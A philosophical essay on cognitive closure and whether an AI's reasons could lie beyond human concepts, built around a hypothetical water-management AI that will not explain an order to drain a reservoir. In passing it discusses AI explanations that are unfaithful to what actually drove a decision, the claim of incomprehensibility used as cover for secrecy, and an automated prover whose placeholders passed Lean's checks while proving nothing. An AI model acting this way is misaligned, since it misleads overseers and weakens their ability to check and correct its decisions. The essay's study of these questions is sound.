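# Cognitive closure and machine reasoning that no human concepts could express

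## What it would mean for a machine's reasons to be beyond us

A kind of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot reach it, as a monkey's mind presumably cannot grasp the idea of an electron. Philosophers have mostly applied the term "cognitive closure" to human beings and old puzzles such as how brains give rise to consciousness, but it is now also used to discuss machine reasoning. An artificial intelligence might one day make better decisions than any person, for reasons that no person could understand even with a patient explanation, and people might still have to live under those decisions. People disagree about whether this is possible in principle, partly because they confuse several ways in which a reason can be out of reach.

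### The reservoir case

Suppose an AI has managed a region's water supply for eight years, and has done it better than the engineers who did it before. One April, with a dry summer forecast, it orders the operators to drain a nearly full reservoir. The water board asks why. The system replies that it has a reason but cannot explain it in terms any human could follow.

That reply might mean any of five things:

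- The system will not say. It, or the company that runs it, could give the reason and is keeping it secret.
- The hearer lacks training. A specialist in dams would follow the reason at once, and the members of the board would not.
- The reason would take too long to state. Every step in it is ordinary, but nobody would live to hear the last one.
- The reason depends on a concept that people lack now but could learn, much as students learn what entropy is.
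- The reason depends on a concept that no human mind could hold, whatever time, memory or teaching it had.

The reply that no human could follow the machine's reasons is a lie if the obstacle is secrecy, and false if the obstacle is training, since some humans could follow them. If the reasons are too long for any human to follow, the reply is true for practical purposes. If they depend on a concept that people could learn, it is true this April but perhaps not in five years. It is true without qualification only if the reasons depend on a concept no human could hold. The board cannot tell which case it faces, because the reply would be worded the same way in each, and a company with something to hide would have a strong incentive to let people believe that no human could ever understand.

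### Burrell's three kinds of opacity

Secrecy, lack of training and length are familiar from older arguments about algorithms. In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of algorithmic opacity that earlier writers had often conflated. John Danaher gave them short names in *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions. Opacity is intentional when the people who run an algorithm conceal how it works, illiterate when only people with technical training could read the algorithm, and intrinsic when it comes from a mismatch between how humans and algorithms make sense of the world.

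Intentional opacity usually has a motive that the system's owners will admit to, either protecting a trade secret or stopping people from gaming the system. For example, farmers who knew which gauge readings trigger a cut in their allocation could pump early. Danaher thought this kind of opacity should be the easiest to address, because legislators can change the laws that protect the secrecy or appoint auditors to inspect the system on the public's behalf. It has not always been easy. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) discusses COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether an offender will reoffend. COMPAS is a statistical model simple enough for anyone to understand, and later research found that it predicted no better than untrained volunteers with a little information. Its developer claimed trade secret protection, and in *State v. Loomis* (2016)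 the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not compel disclosure. The court allowed judges to keep consulting the program at sentencing as long as they received warnings about it.

The remedies for illiterate opacity are teaching people to code and training journalists who can explain code to others. Intrinsic opacity is harder to remedy. Burrell's examples include programs that large teams have assembled from older code, and learning systems that revise their own rules while processing billions of examples, each with thousands of properties. Danaher saw no remedy except to redesign the system so that it does not rely on such mechanisms.

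Intrinsic opacity corresponds roughly to a reason that would take too long to state. Most of the causes on Burrell's list produce too much material, which a reader with unlimited time and memory could in principle get through, although the word "mismatch" suggests something deeper. In *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, the philosopher Thomas Hofweber (2018) gives the example of the exact distance between every grain of sand on Earth and every other. There are about 10²⁴ grains, which makes roughly 5 × 10⁴⁷ distances. No one will ever state that whole fact, though anyone could state any part of it. Hofweber calls such facts "de facto ineffable", or inexpressible in practice. A "completely ineffable" fact is inexpressible in principle, meaning that minds like ours could not think or say it even with unlimited time and memory.

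Hofweber (Oxford University Press, 2017) also distinguished two kinds of ignorance. In regular ignorance, people can ask a question but don't know the answer, as when the board doesn't know whether the dam's foundation is cracked. In deep ignorance, people cannot represent the fact at all, so they cannot even ask whether it holds. If the system's reason is of the second kind, then publishing the code, educating the board or waiting a thousand years would not help the board understand it.

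Rost similarly distinguishes opacity, where people lack the tools to see the reasoning, from incomprehensibility, where they have full access to it and still cannot follow it. A judge's 200-page opinion is hard to read, but a diligent reader can follow it because judge and reader share a cognitive architecture. The distinction is useful, though "cannot follow" could cover both the sand example and the completely ineffable, which call for different arguments.

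It is also easy to confuse a concept people have yet to learn with one they could never hold. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, first note that a machine might propose research directions that no scientific community was likely to hit on, and that once somebody has stated such an idea, scientists can discuss and test it like any other. Their main interest is in a stronger case, which they call xeno-representations: distinctions inside a model for which no adequate concept exists in the human repertoire. But the repertoire can grow, as it did with entropy, a concept nobody had in 1750. The absence of a concept today is evidence that people have not needed it or have not found it, and a further argument is needed to show that they could never hold it.

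### Concepts, representations and superintelligence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes concepts as the building blocks of thoughts and says that people use concepts to sort things, draw inferences, learn and make decisions. Nicholas Shea writes in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that many theorists also require concepts to recombine freely, so that someone who can think that the river is high and that the reservoir is empty can also think that the river is empty.

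Sorting alone is not enough. English speakers hear /r/ and /l/ as different sounds without needing any idea of /r/ that they could use in deliberate thought. A machine could likewise sort the states of a river into two groups with great reliability, and that would not yet show that it had a concept, let alone one that people lack. Nor does a missing word show a missing concept. Russian speakers must choose between *goluboy* for lighter blue and *siniy* for darker blue where English speakers can just say "blue", and an English speaker can learn the difference in a minute. (Shea's own definition ties concepts to conscious deliberation, which would rule out unconscious machines by fiat. For a machine it seems better to ask only for a unit that it uses to sort, infer and combine.)

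"Representation" is a broader term for any state of a mind or machine that stands for something. Most current AI systems are neural networks, large collections of simple numerical units whose connections change during training. Their representations are usually patterns of activations, the values that the units take while the network processes an input. In large language models, the networks behind chatbots, some units respond to places, others to expressions of time and others to sentence structure, according to *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025). Researchers can also change these patterns. Pierucci and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model refused requests far less often when the experimenters removed a pattern associated with refusal, and more often when they added it.

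Engineers can find a representation in a machine without being able to say what it stands for. In a machine that runs a water system, they might find a pattern that appears before every order to drain, suppress it, and see the orders stop, yet still have no idea what the pattern means. This would show a limit of human minds only if no concept that people could acquire would fit the pattern. Otherwise, the engineers just haven't worked out its meaning yet.

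A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best human thinkers at nearly every intellectual task. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a higher standard in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. Their superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time. They point out that even this system would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, since physics and the theory of computation limit it too.

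These definitions don't require concepts that people lack. A system could meet them by thinking faster and remembering more, using ideas that every engineer already has. Genewein and colleagues give one argument for expecting such concepts, which they take from Neil Lawrence. Humans can communicate only a small fraction of what they process, so they have to rely on coarse abstractions. A machine that can communicate much more may not need those, and might form finer or very different ones. However, models trained on human data seem to pick up human abstractions to some degree, and Genewein and colleagues leave open whether that is enough. The water system also need not be a superintelligence, since it could reason about rivers in ways unfamiliar to people and still be incompetent at everything else.

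### What justifies a decision and what produced it

The "reason" for a decision can mean the considerations that make it a good decision, or the process that led the decider to it. In people, the two often differ. An old dam keeper hears a change in the sound of the spillway, feels uneasy and opens the gates. The next day an inspector finds water seeping through the foundation. Anybody can understand that the seepage justified opening the gates, but the decision came from something in the keeper's hearing and memory that the keeper could not describe.

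The reservoir order could be like that. The system might have found, through billions of numerical operations that nobody can follow, that the dam wall will give way in the next flood. The justification would then fit in a sentence, even though the process that led to it would be inexpressible, at least in practice.

The reverse is also possible, where humans can express the process but not the justification. Suppose the system generates a million sluice schedules at random, runs each one on a simulator of the river basin, and issues the schedule with the least flood damage and the fewest dry taps. A schoolchild could follow this method. The board now knows what produced the order, but it may still not understand why emptying this reservoir in April is better than the alternatives. If the answer lies in some regularity of the basin that no human concept captures, that justification is inexpressible.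 The schedule's score is a limited justification, since it gives the board grounds to trust the order but doesn't explain what is good about an empty reservoir.

Arguments about machine reasoning often assume that if people cannot understand how a system reached a decision, they cannot fully assess its justification either. Rost argues this about citizens and a superintelligent system whose reasoning processes exceed human comprehension. The conclusion follows only if the considerations offered in support of the decision are also beyond human comprehension. A system could find a decision through operations no person can perform, then support it with considerations that everyone can weigh. Those considerations may be beyond us in just the decisions where the machine's advantage is greatest, but that is a separate claim, and whether such decisions can be legitimate depends largely on it.

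Even when a system gives reasons that everyone can weigh, those reasons may not be why it acted. The wall might really be cracked, and the system might have ordered the draining for a quite different purpose. A faithful explanation reports what in fact produced the decision. The crack justifies this order whether or not the explanation is faithful, but an unfaithful explanation gives the board little idea of what the system will order next.

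### Understanding a reason and checking a decision

The board might give up on the reason and ask only whether the order is right, which is sometimes an easier question. *Automation Without Understanding* (Jun-Yong Park, 2026) describes a case from mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians published a companion paper the same day that verified the argument and put it into human mathematical language. Besides verifying the argument, human experts had to discuss, simplify and improve it before other mathematicians could absorb it. Park distinguishes a proof, which is a product, from understanding, which is a capacity.

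A computer can do some of the checking without any understanding. Lean, a language for writing proofs, lets a machine test whether each step follows by rule, but the test covers only what somebody has written in Lean. When one team used an automated system to put the Erdős disproof into Lean, the system filled a gap in Lean's library with placeholders that passed the test but proved nothing. Another team finished by assuming the two deepest theorems without proof. Park wants AI systems to state the claims behind a serious decision in a form that machines can check, but grants that a valid proof may still rest on false premises or answer a badly specified question.

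For the reservoir, such a claim might be that across ten thousand simulated summers, draining in April leaves the towns with more water in September than any other schedule on a list. Independent engineers could rerun the simulations without knowing why the result comes out as it does. They would have to know that the simulator behaves like the river and that water in September is what the region wants. The board has to settle the second point in its own concepts. So people can partly check the order even if the reason for it is inexpressible in principle. They can check for consequences they can describe, such as dry taps and flooded houses, but not for a benefit they can't describe, and some of the checks will come only after the reservoir is empty.

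Understanding an explanation doesn't guarantee that it is correct either. The board could follow an explanation about a cracked wall when there is no crack. But understanding helps people trace a fault, which checking one order at a time does not. Park observes that automated treatment plants keep engineers who understand water chemistry for this purpose, since every sophisticated system eventually fails in a way its designers did not foresee.

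### Two opposed positions

One position is that human minds, like any others, form concepts in a particular way, which may not let them understand everything. Colin McGinn defined cognitive closure in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) and argued that a monkey may grasp things that are closed to a rat, and that we may grasp things that are closed to a monkey. A machine that forms concepts differently might then have reasons that are closed to us, and the system's reply to the board could be literally true.

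The physicist David Deutsch holds that no concept is inherently beyond human beings. In his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *David Deutsch*, he said that human brains can run any program, apart from limits of speed and memory, and that technology can extend both as far as any other entity's. He calls a being that can understand anything that can be explained a universal explainer. If people are universal explainers, the reason for draining the reservoir is at worst very long or very unfamiliar, and the board needs time, better equipment and a good teacher to understand it.

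## Cognitive closure and the arguments for it

### The definition and the Humean mind

McGinn coined the term "cognitive closure" to explain why philosophers have made so little headway on how the brain gives rise to conscious experience. He calls a type of mind M, rather than an individual thinker, cognitively closed to a property or theory if "the concept-forming procedures at M's disposal" cannot extend to a grasp of the property or an understanding of the theory.

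A property is just as real when some type of mind is closed to it, as the invisible parts of the spectrum are as real as the visible parts. Closure also requires that the obstacle lie in the thinker. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, give the example of regions beyond the edge of the visible universe. Nobody on Earth can observe them, but an alien of any intelligence would face the same obstacle, so this is not a limit of human minds. They add that closure has to hold in principle, which excludes problems that people have merely lacked the time or money to solve.

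David Hume thought that all our ideas are copies of sense impressions. McGinn thinks Hume was wrong about people, but he asks the reader to imagine a "Humean mind" that does work this way. It could notice and measure how much harder a gas in a sealed flask presses on the glass as it warms up. But it could not explain the effect, because the explanation involves molecules, and a Humean mind has no impression of a molecule to copy. It might always feel that something needed explaining.

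People have done better than that, since they have the idea of a molecule. But McGinn sees no guarantee that the way human minds form concepts is good enough for every problem people can notice. He found this idea in John Locke, who believed that humans could never have a true science of matter. McGinn admits that Locke now looks to have been wrong about matter, which is a reason to be careful about claiming that any other subject is closed to human minds.

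### Problems, mysteries and bounded minds

Before the term "cognitive closure" came into use, the linguist Noam Chomsky had divided open questions into problems, which human minds could in principle solve, and mysteries, which they could not. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, illustrates the difference with heredity. Nobody knew how parents pass on their traits before Crick and Watson worked out the structure of DNA, but this was a problem rather than a mystery, because people could understand the answer once somebody found it.

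Chomsky attributes science to an inborn "science forming faculty". He had already argued that children pick up language so easily because they are born with a theory of what grammars are like, so no child could learn a language with a very different grammar in the normal way. He thinks the science forming faculty similarly puts some theories within human reach and others beyond it, and that scientists from another planet might be able to reach different ones. He does not claim to know which of today's unsolved questions are beyond us.

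In *The Modularity of Mind*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983) defined "epistemic boundedness" as the idea that built-in constraints limit the problems human beings can solve, and hence what they can know. He argued that anything that thinks must have some internal structure, and he found it hard to see how a structure could fail to rule out some beliefs. This argument doesn't depend on evolution. If it is right, it applies to every finite mind, so there would also be thoughts that a superintelligence could not think. Fodor also argued from a puzzle about how anyone learns a new basic concept at all.

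### The argument from biology

Critics call the view that some questions are beyond us "mysterianism". Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, replies that they should call it "truism", at least if they accept modern biology. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Human beings are organisms, and their minds, like their limbs, develop from a genetic endowment.
2. An endowment that makes one path of development possible rules out others. Whatever lets us grow arms and legs also prevents us from growing wings.
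3. So our endowment rules out some ways of thinking.
4. So there are truths about the world that we cannot think.

Vlerick accepts everything except the last step. He says that being unable to think in a certain way is different from being unable to think about a certain thing. Suppose one creature locates points on a plane by two numbers, as on graph paper, and another divides the plane into squares, then each square into smaller squares, and so on. Each may be unable to use the other's method, yet both can pick out the same point as precisely as they like. Similarly, a bat can find by echo the same fly that a frog finds by sight.

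This is a good objection to the inference, but the example favors the objection because both creatures can describe every point. A creature that could divide the plane into only four squares would also have a structure, yet it couldn't tell most places apart. We can't tell which of these creatures human thought resembles just from knowing that it has a structure. Vlerick grants this. He claims only that built-in limits do not entail closure, and he leaves open that we might be closed to something.

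McGinn has come to doubt the simple version of this argument too. In *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, he asks why being good at knowing some things should make a creature bad at knowing others, and finds no obvious reason. He prefers the explanation that brains use scarce resources, so animals tend to have the mental abilities they need to survive and few others that use many resources. This makes gaps in what a creature can know likely, but doesn't identify them. People also know a great deal that no ancestor needed, as a by-product of abilities that were useful, so McGinn concludes that suspected gaps need examining one by one. Writing things down would largely overcome some of the limits he lists, such as losing the thread of a long sentence or forgetting the past.

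### Rats, monkeys and questions

The comparison with animals can also stand as an argument by itself. All other animals seem to be closed to truths that people grasp. Chomsky's example is the rat, which cannot learn to run a maze whose correct turnings follow the prime numbers, no matter how much training it gets, because it has no concept of a prime. Human beings are animals too. So we are probably closed to some truths that a different kind of mind could grasp. (Hofweber starts from the same comparison, though his concern is with facts that no human language could state.)

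An analogy like this fails if people differ from rats and monkeys in a relevant way, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought they did. In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of a book of McGinn's essays, Dennett (1991) pointed out that a monkey understands neither the questions about electrons nor the answers: "The monkey isn't baffled, not even a little bit." We are baffled by consciousness, which means that we understand the question. Dennett asked for an example of any creature that definitely understands a question but definitely cannot understand its answer.

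In 2003 Uriah Kriegel also objected to the argument for closure, and added a more direct argument against closure from the logic of questions. In his view, understanding a problem means understanding what would count as solving it, so it would be incoherent to say that people understand the problem of consciousness but could never understand the solution. Demircioğlu (2017), in *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism*, finds neither the objection nor the direct argument convincing. Demircioğlu has also criticized McGinn, however, arguing elsewhere that McGinn's reasons for believing in closure contradict his claim that a natural solution exists, as Işıkgil (2017) reports in *An Analysis on McGinn's Mysterianism*.

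One reason to doubt Kriegel's principle is that a question can be asked without any of the concepts its answer needs. The Humean mind asks why the warm flask is under more pressure, using only ideas of warmth, glass and pushing, but the answer is about molecules. It knows that a solution would have to account for the pressure, but this does not give it the means to understand one.

The Humean mind is imaginary, and Dennett wanted a real creature. McGinn mentions children, who can often appreciate a problem long before they could formulate the solution, but their limitation is temporary. The best real candidate may be the rat in the maze, which is looking for the turning that leads to the food when the answer involves prime numbers. Dennett could say that looking for food is not the same as understanding a question. That may be true, but if understanding a question requires being able to put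 it into words, then only human beings understand questions, and no animal could have supplied the example he asked for. The absence of an example would then be due to animals' lack of language, and would not show that a creature able to ask a question must be able to understand the answer.

Dennett also used some of Chomsky's and Fodor's own views to argue against them. Both had praised the human ability to parse an unlimited number of sentences. Dennett asked why people who can understand every sentence of their language couldn't understand the ones that best express the solution to a problem said to be beyond them. His argument assumes that such sentences exist, but the two sides disagree about whether every truth can be expressed in some human language.

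Anyone who has the concepts of a reservoir, an order and a reason can ask why the system ordered a reservoir to be drained. Being able to ask therefore gives the water board little assurance that it could understand the answer.

### Why consciousness might be closed to us

The arguments from biology and from animals would show at most that something is closed to us, without saying what. McGinn tried to show it for a particular case, and his argument has more steps:

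1. Some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, accounts for consciousness. The alternative is a miracle. Life comes from lifeless matter through natural properties, whether or not anyone knows them, and consciousness must be similar.
2. People can look for P in two places: in consciousness, by introspection, or in the brain, by observation.
3. Introspection does not find it. Attending closely to a pain reveals the pain, and nothing about how the pain depends on nerve cells.
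4. Observing the brain does not find it either. The senses present things in space, with shapes, sizes and positions, and no property of that kind would make it intelligible that a brain is conscious.
5. Inference from what we observe does not help. Scientists form new concepts by extending what they perceive, as they arrived at molecules by thinking of ordinary objects and making them much smaller. They also bring in only what they need to explain their data. Nobody needs consciousness to explain the physical workings of a brain, so nobody needs the property that explains consciousness.
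6. So human minds are closed to P.

McGinn also made an argument about bats, which find their way by echo. If people had the full theory of how brains produce experience, they would understand how a bat's brain produces a bat's experience, and so they would know what that experience is like. McGinn thinks they can't know this, just as a person born blind can't grasp what it is like to see red, so he concludes that the full theory must be out of reach. Dennett replied that McGinn had assumed these claims about bats and blindness without arguing for them.

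The step about inference is probably the weakest. Pérez (2005), in *Mysteries and Scandals. Transcendental Naturalism and the Future of Philosophy*, objects that physicists and chemists did not form the concepts of energy, spin and valence by analogy with things in space, and asks why the mind should be special. McGinn accepts that physicists moved beyond our intuitive ideas about objects and that linguists did the same for language, so he needs to explain why nobody could do it for consciousness. He had partly anticipated this objection, saying that even a much freer kind of inference would yield only what the physical data require. But researchers can go beyond physical data by recording what people report feeling alongside what their brains are doing, and looking for a theory that covers both.

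In a later essay, McGinn wrote that the missing concepts would fall somewhere between concepts of felt experience and concepts of physical hardware. Dennett thought this was an excellent description of concepts that already existed. Cognitive scientists describe the brain at the level of its "software", which is neither felt experience nor nerve tissue. These descriptions probably have not solved the problem of consciousness, but they show that people can form such intermediate concepts, which McGinn's account of concept formation would not lead us to expect.

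One part of the case does not depend on consciousness. McGinn thinks P may be a simple property that we miss because our way of forming concepts does not lead us to it. He says our descendants will not solve the problem, however large their frontal lobes become, as long as they form their concepts from perception and introspection. In his 1991 review in the London Review of Books, *Too hard for our kind of mind*, Fodor wrote that either we are not smart enough or "we're smart in the wrong way".

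### Having a true theory and grasping it

To "understand" something can mean to have an accurate account of it, or to have the feeling that the account makes sense. Vlerick and Boudry accuse McGinn of sliding from one meaning to the other. His conclusion is that people can never produce the true theory of consciousness, which would be representational closure. His evidence, they say, is that the problem makes the head spin, and this suggests only that people might never find the true theory intuitive. They called this "psychological closure", and later renamed it imaginative closure. They distinguish four predicaments:

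| Can people produce the true theory? | Can they grasp it intuitively? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The earth goes round the sun |
| No | No, even if someone handed it to them | Consciousness, as they read McGinn |
| No | They grasp a false theory in its place | Dualism about mind and body, if McGinn is right |
| Yes | No | Quantum mechanics, perhaps |

On their reading, McGinn overlooks the possibility of a true theory that nobody finds intuitive.

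People can reason correctly about things they cannot picture. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) gives the example of a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Nobody can picture a tesseract as we picture a cube, but anyone can work out with certainty how many edges it has. Sliding a square out of its own plane makes a cube. The square's 4 edges appear twice, once at the start of the slide and once at the end, and each of its 4 corners traces a new edge, so the cube has 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 edges. Sliding the cube in a fourth direction makes a tesseract. The cube's 12 edges appear twice and each of its 8 corners traces a new edge, so the tesseract has 12 + 12 + 8 = 32 edges.

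Quantum mechanics is a harder test because it describes the actual world. It allows a particle to be in a superposition, which people often describe as being in two places at once. Physicists use the theory to make extremely accurate predictions, but Richard Feynman, who knew it as well as anyone, said that nobody understands it. Boudry and colleagues ask whether human minds are cognitively closed to the quantum world. If they are, closure is compatible with excellent science and much less alarming than it sounded. If they are not, feeling baffled by a subject is poor evidence that we are closed to it.

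Chomsky gives a similar account of gravity but draws a gloomier conclusion. He says Galileo and his successors considered a theory intelligible only if a craftsman could in principle build a machine that worked the same way. Newton's gravity acts across empty space without contact, which Newton himself called an absurdity. Later physicists got used to this, in Chomsky's view by lowering their aim from finding the world intelligible to finding theories of it intelligible. He would therefore agree that people can have a true theory without grasping what it describes, but he considers that a loss.

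It seems less clear how permanent the loss is. Boudry and colleagues point out that the ideas of a moving earth and deadly invisible germs also once offended common sense. Physics students start by picturing atoms as tiny solar systems, learn where that picture fails, and move on to better ones. After some years they often sense that a result is wrong before doing the calculation. Few would say they can picture the quantum world, but they have some intuition for it beyond the equations.

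The charge of equivocation applies to McGinn's descriptions of spinning heads and to the step in his 1989 argument where he asks readers to imagine something visible in the brain that would remove the mystery. It does not apply to the step about inference, which concerns the concepts people can form. If that step worked, it would establish representational closure, and Pérez's examples answer it better than the charge of equivocation does.

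Imaginative closure would be much easier for the water board to deal with than the other kind. The board's engineers could write down the system's reason, calculate with it and test it, as physicists do with quantum mechanics, even if none of them ever found it intuitive.

### Pencils, telescopes and other people

Most of these arguments treat the human mind as a brain working alone. Dennett observed that nobody's bare brain can do long division, let alone calculus. Many people can do both with pencil and paper. Vlerick compares judging human knowledge by our inborn abilities to judging a crane by its operator's strength.

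Boudry and colleagues argue against closure mainly on the grounds that people can extend their minds with tools and by working together. Writing extends memory. Mathematics and computers let scientists model a climate that none of them could hold in mind. Instruments convert ultraviolet light and gravitational waves into forms the senses can detect. Physicists as a group understand every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, though probably no single physicist does. These aids can be combined, and nobody knows what the next one will be, so nobody can point to a fixed limit on what people can understand.

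In one thought experiment, alien anthropologists visit Earth 40,000 years ago and report that humans will never understand curved space-time, because they evolved among medium-sized objects moving at low speeds. Human brains have hardly changed since then, but people now understand curved space-time, so the report would have been wrong.

The natural reply is that such aids add memory and speed, whereas McGinn's argument concerns the kind of concepts we form. Vlerick answers that aids can also change how people reason. For example, Kant argued that people could think of space and time only as absolute and independent, but Einstein, using mathematics that others had developed, thought of them differently.

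If there is a limit, Boudry and colleagues expect progress to become gradually harder, with each step taking more effort than the last but no particular step being impossible. The truths beyond the limit would then be inexpressible in practice rather than in principle. Boudry and colleagues also think that the burden of proof lies with the pessimists. Anyone who calls a problem closed should show that no possible combination of aids, including those not yet invented, would bring us any closer to solving it. McGinn in particular would have to know a good deal about consciousness, the human mind and why the two don't fit, which is hard to reconcile with his view that consciousness is beyond our understanding.

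This demand works well against the confident claim that a particular problem is closed, but less well against the general suspicion that some problem is. Nobody can survey every aid that people might invent, so nobody could meet the demand even if closure were real. An optimist who claims that some combination of aids will work for every problem has an equally large claim to prove. The historical record is also lopsided, because it includes many things that once looked unthinkable and turned out not to be, but could not include a truth that no human could think. Boudry and colleagues conclude only that pessimism is premature, and allow that some areas of reality may never be fully represented.

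### When someone already has the answer

McGinn asks whether people could work out P from what they observe and feel, without a teacher, since as far as anyone knows no mind on Earth has grasped it. But if the water board's system has a reason for draining the reservoir, that reason is not beyond every mind. McGinn would call it at most relatively closed, as arithmetic is closed to armadillos and open to us. If he is right about frontal lobes, the system's intelligence would not put the reason beyond people unless the system also formed its concepts in a different way from us. He could just about make sense of a mind that formed all its concepts without relying on perception or introspection, roughly as we think about numbers.

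Fodor, in the London Review of Books, doubted that there was much difference between having no explanation of consciousness and having one that only God can understand. With a reservoir, the difference could show up in practice, because a system that acted on an explanation nobody else understood might manage the water correctly year after year.

The possibility of being taught weakens a good part of McGinn's case. His claim that data about the brain would never lead scientists to P is about discovery, and every year students learn ideas they would never have discovered. The four predicaments also leave out a pupil who could not have produced the theory but understands it once someone explains it. McGinn comes close to this case when he imagines God giving us P, which he thinks would make the mystery disappear. He adds that this is impossible, because we are permanently blocked from forming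 the concept, but his argument about inference shows at most that we would not form it unaided. His definition covers all the concept-forming procedures available to a mind, and for human beings these surely include learning from someone who knows.

The remaining cases are those where teaching seems to fail. Locke compared trying to say what solidity ultimately is to trying to cure a blind man by talking to him. If McGinn is right about blindness, a sighted teacher with perfect English could not get a person born blind to grasp what red looks like. McGinn has since noted that one could convey an experience by causing the other person to have it, though not by words. A machine might likewise teach with more than words, using simulations, new instruments, or changes to the pupil's senses. It is also unclear how many of a machine's reasons would be as hard to put into words as the look of red.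 The reason for draining a reservoir presumably concerns water, rock and towns, not what anything feels like.

People may be able to talk about a thing even when a teacher cannot convey the concept of it. McGinn (2021), in *Cognitive Closure De Dicto and De Re*, points out that we lack the concept of a bat's experience but are in causal contact with it and can refer to it. Vlerick describes a colour-blind man who identifies red things by asking his wife, and people who identify acids with litmus paper. Suppose the system's reason depended on a state of the river that no human could conceive. The system could name the state K and supply a meter that lit up whenever the river was in K. The operators could then use the name to record which days were K days, and check whether draining on those days prevented shortages. Chemists who started with litmus could go on to find out what an acid is,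 but if K is beyond human concepts, the operators will never find out what K is.

One could also treat the system as another aid to thought, like a computer or a colleague. The physicists who found the Higgs boson understood it together, and perhaps the board, its engineers and the machine would understand the order to drain together. But presumably every part of the Higgs discovery has a physicist who understands it. Here only the machine would understand the decisive part, so the board would have nobody who could explain it to the towns downstream.

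## Facts that no human language could state

The arguments for cognitive closure assume that there could be truths which no human can think or say. Nobody can give an example, because giving one would mean stating it. That alone is no reason to reject the idea. A librarian who counts 999 books on a shelf that should hold 1,000 knows that a book is missing without knowing which. Talking about a fact that nobody can state is not a contradiction either, since "nobody can state it" describes the fact without stating it. It is harder to say what could lead us to believe that another being had thoughts we could not translate, and the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that nothing could.

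### Davidson on languages nobody can translate

Philosophers and linguists had often suggested that different peoples, or scientists of different periods, see the world through "conceptual schemes" that can't be translated into one another. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, denied that this made sense. He treated languages as sharing a scheme when people can translate between them, so if a scheme were wholly different from ours, we could not translate any significant part of its language.

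Suppose engineers find that the water system has filled its memory with long strings of symbols that nobody can interpret. Are the symbols a language? One quick answer, which Davidson considered, is that any evidence that we cannot interpret them at all is also evidence that they are not a language. He thought this was true but did not want to make it true by definition, so he looked for another way to recognize a language we couldn't translate.

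On one account, a language organizes the world. But organizing a closet means arranging the shoes and shirts in it, so to say that a system's symbols organize the world, we would have to say which things they sort. We could do that only if we and the system picked out the same things, and then we could begin to translate. On the other account, a language fits the evidence. Davidson replied that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply a true theory. An alien scheme would then be "largely true but not translatable", and he thought we have no idea of truth independent of translation. He relied on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to yield, for every sentence, a statement like this: "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. Here "snow is white" translates the German sentence, so if we could never translate a sentence, we could never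 complete the statement for it.

The appeal to Tarski looks like the weakest step. His condition covers how to state, in our own language, when a given sentence is true. It doesn't obviously follow that a sentence can be true only if we can state this. Nobody has deciphered Linear A, a script of Bronze Age Crete, yet scholars can reasonably believe that some of the tablets give a true count of somebody's goods, based on the layout, where the tablets were found, and the numerals, which they can read. Davidson could answer that the numerals make this a partial failure of translation, and that someone may yet decipher the rest. But the example suggests that some of our evidence that something is a language can come from sources other than translating it.

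Davidson considered a case in which we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asked how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. We would have only their word for it, and might begin to wonder whether we had understood Saturnian correctly. The water board would face the same doubt if it asked a second AI system to vouch for the first one's untranslatable notes.

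Davidson dealt separately with partial failure, where we can translate only some of a language. He argued that we can interpret other people only by assuming that they are right about most things, because we work out what their words mean by matching the sentences they accept with the circumstances in which they accept them. Ketches and yawls, for example, both have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands. If a friend with good eyesight watches a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl, the friend probably uses the word differently and has not misjudged the position of the mast. But no general principle forces us to attribute a difference to someone's concepts rather than their beliefs. If the water system kept calling a three-quarters-full reservoir "full", the board could attribute this to a false belief about the water level or to an unusual concept of fullness. Davidson concluded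 that we could never be in a position to judge that someone's concepts were radically different from ours. He added that we could not intelligibly say that everyone shares one conceptual scheme, either.

Davidson's argument counts against a machine whose thinking is entirely alien, but it leaves room for one with a few concepts that have no human equivalent. He accepted that one language may have a word that nothing in another language matches, and that we can make sense of such gaps as long as they are local, because we can translate what surrounds them. The water system's gap would be local, since it answered the board in English, can discuss rainfall, sluices and towns, and claims to have just one reason that it cannot put into words.

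It might still be hard to find out what such a concept was. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998), causation is indispensable to Davidson's account of meaning. An interpreter looks for something in the surroundings that causes both the speaker's utterance and the interpreter's own response. This works for "the reservoir is full", because everyone can see the water. It would fail for a word the system used in response to something no person could detect, at least until somebody built an instrument to detect it.

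### Nagel's nine-year-olds

The best-known reply to Davidson comes from Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986). Nagel imagines a world whose people all stay at the mental age of nine. Much of mathematics would be beyond them but still true. If one of them suspected that there were truths none of them could ever conceive, that person would be right. There could also be beings whose understanding exceeds ours as ours exceeds the nine-year-olds', and who could list truths that we will never grasp. Nagel concludes that those truths would remain even if no such beings existed.

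Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, objects that Nagel only explains why it is natural to believe in truths that no human language could state. Davidson appealed to Tarski to justify departing from this natural view, and Nagel never discusses that appeal. Edward compares Nagel's argument to arguing against determinism by explaining why people find it natural to believe in free will.

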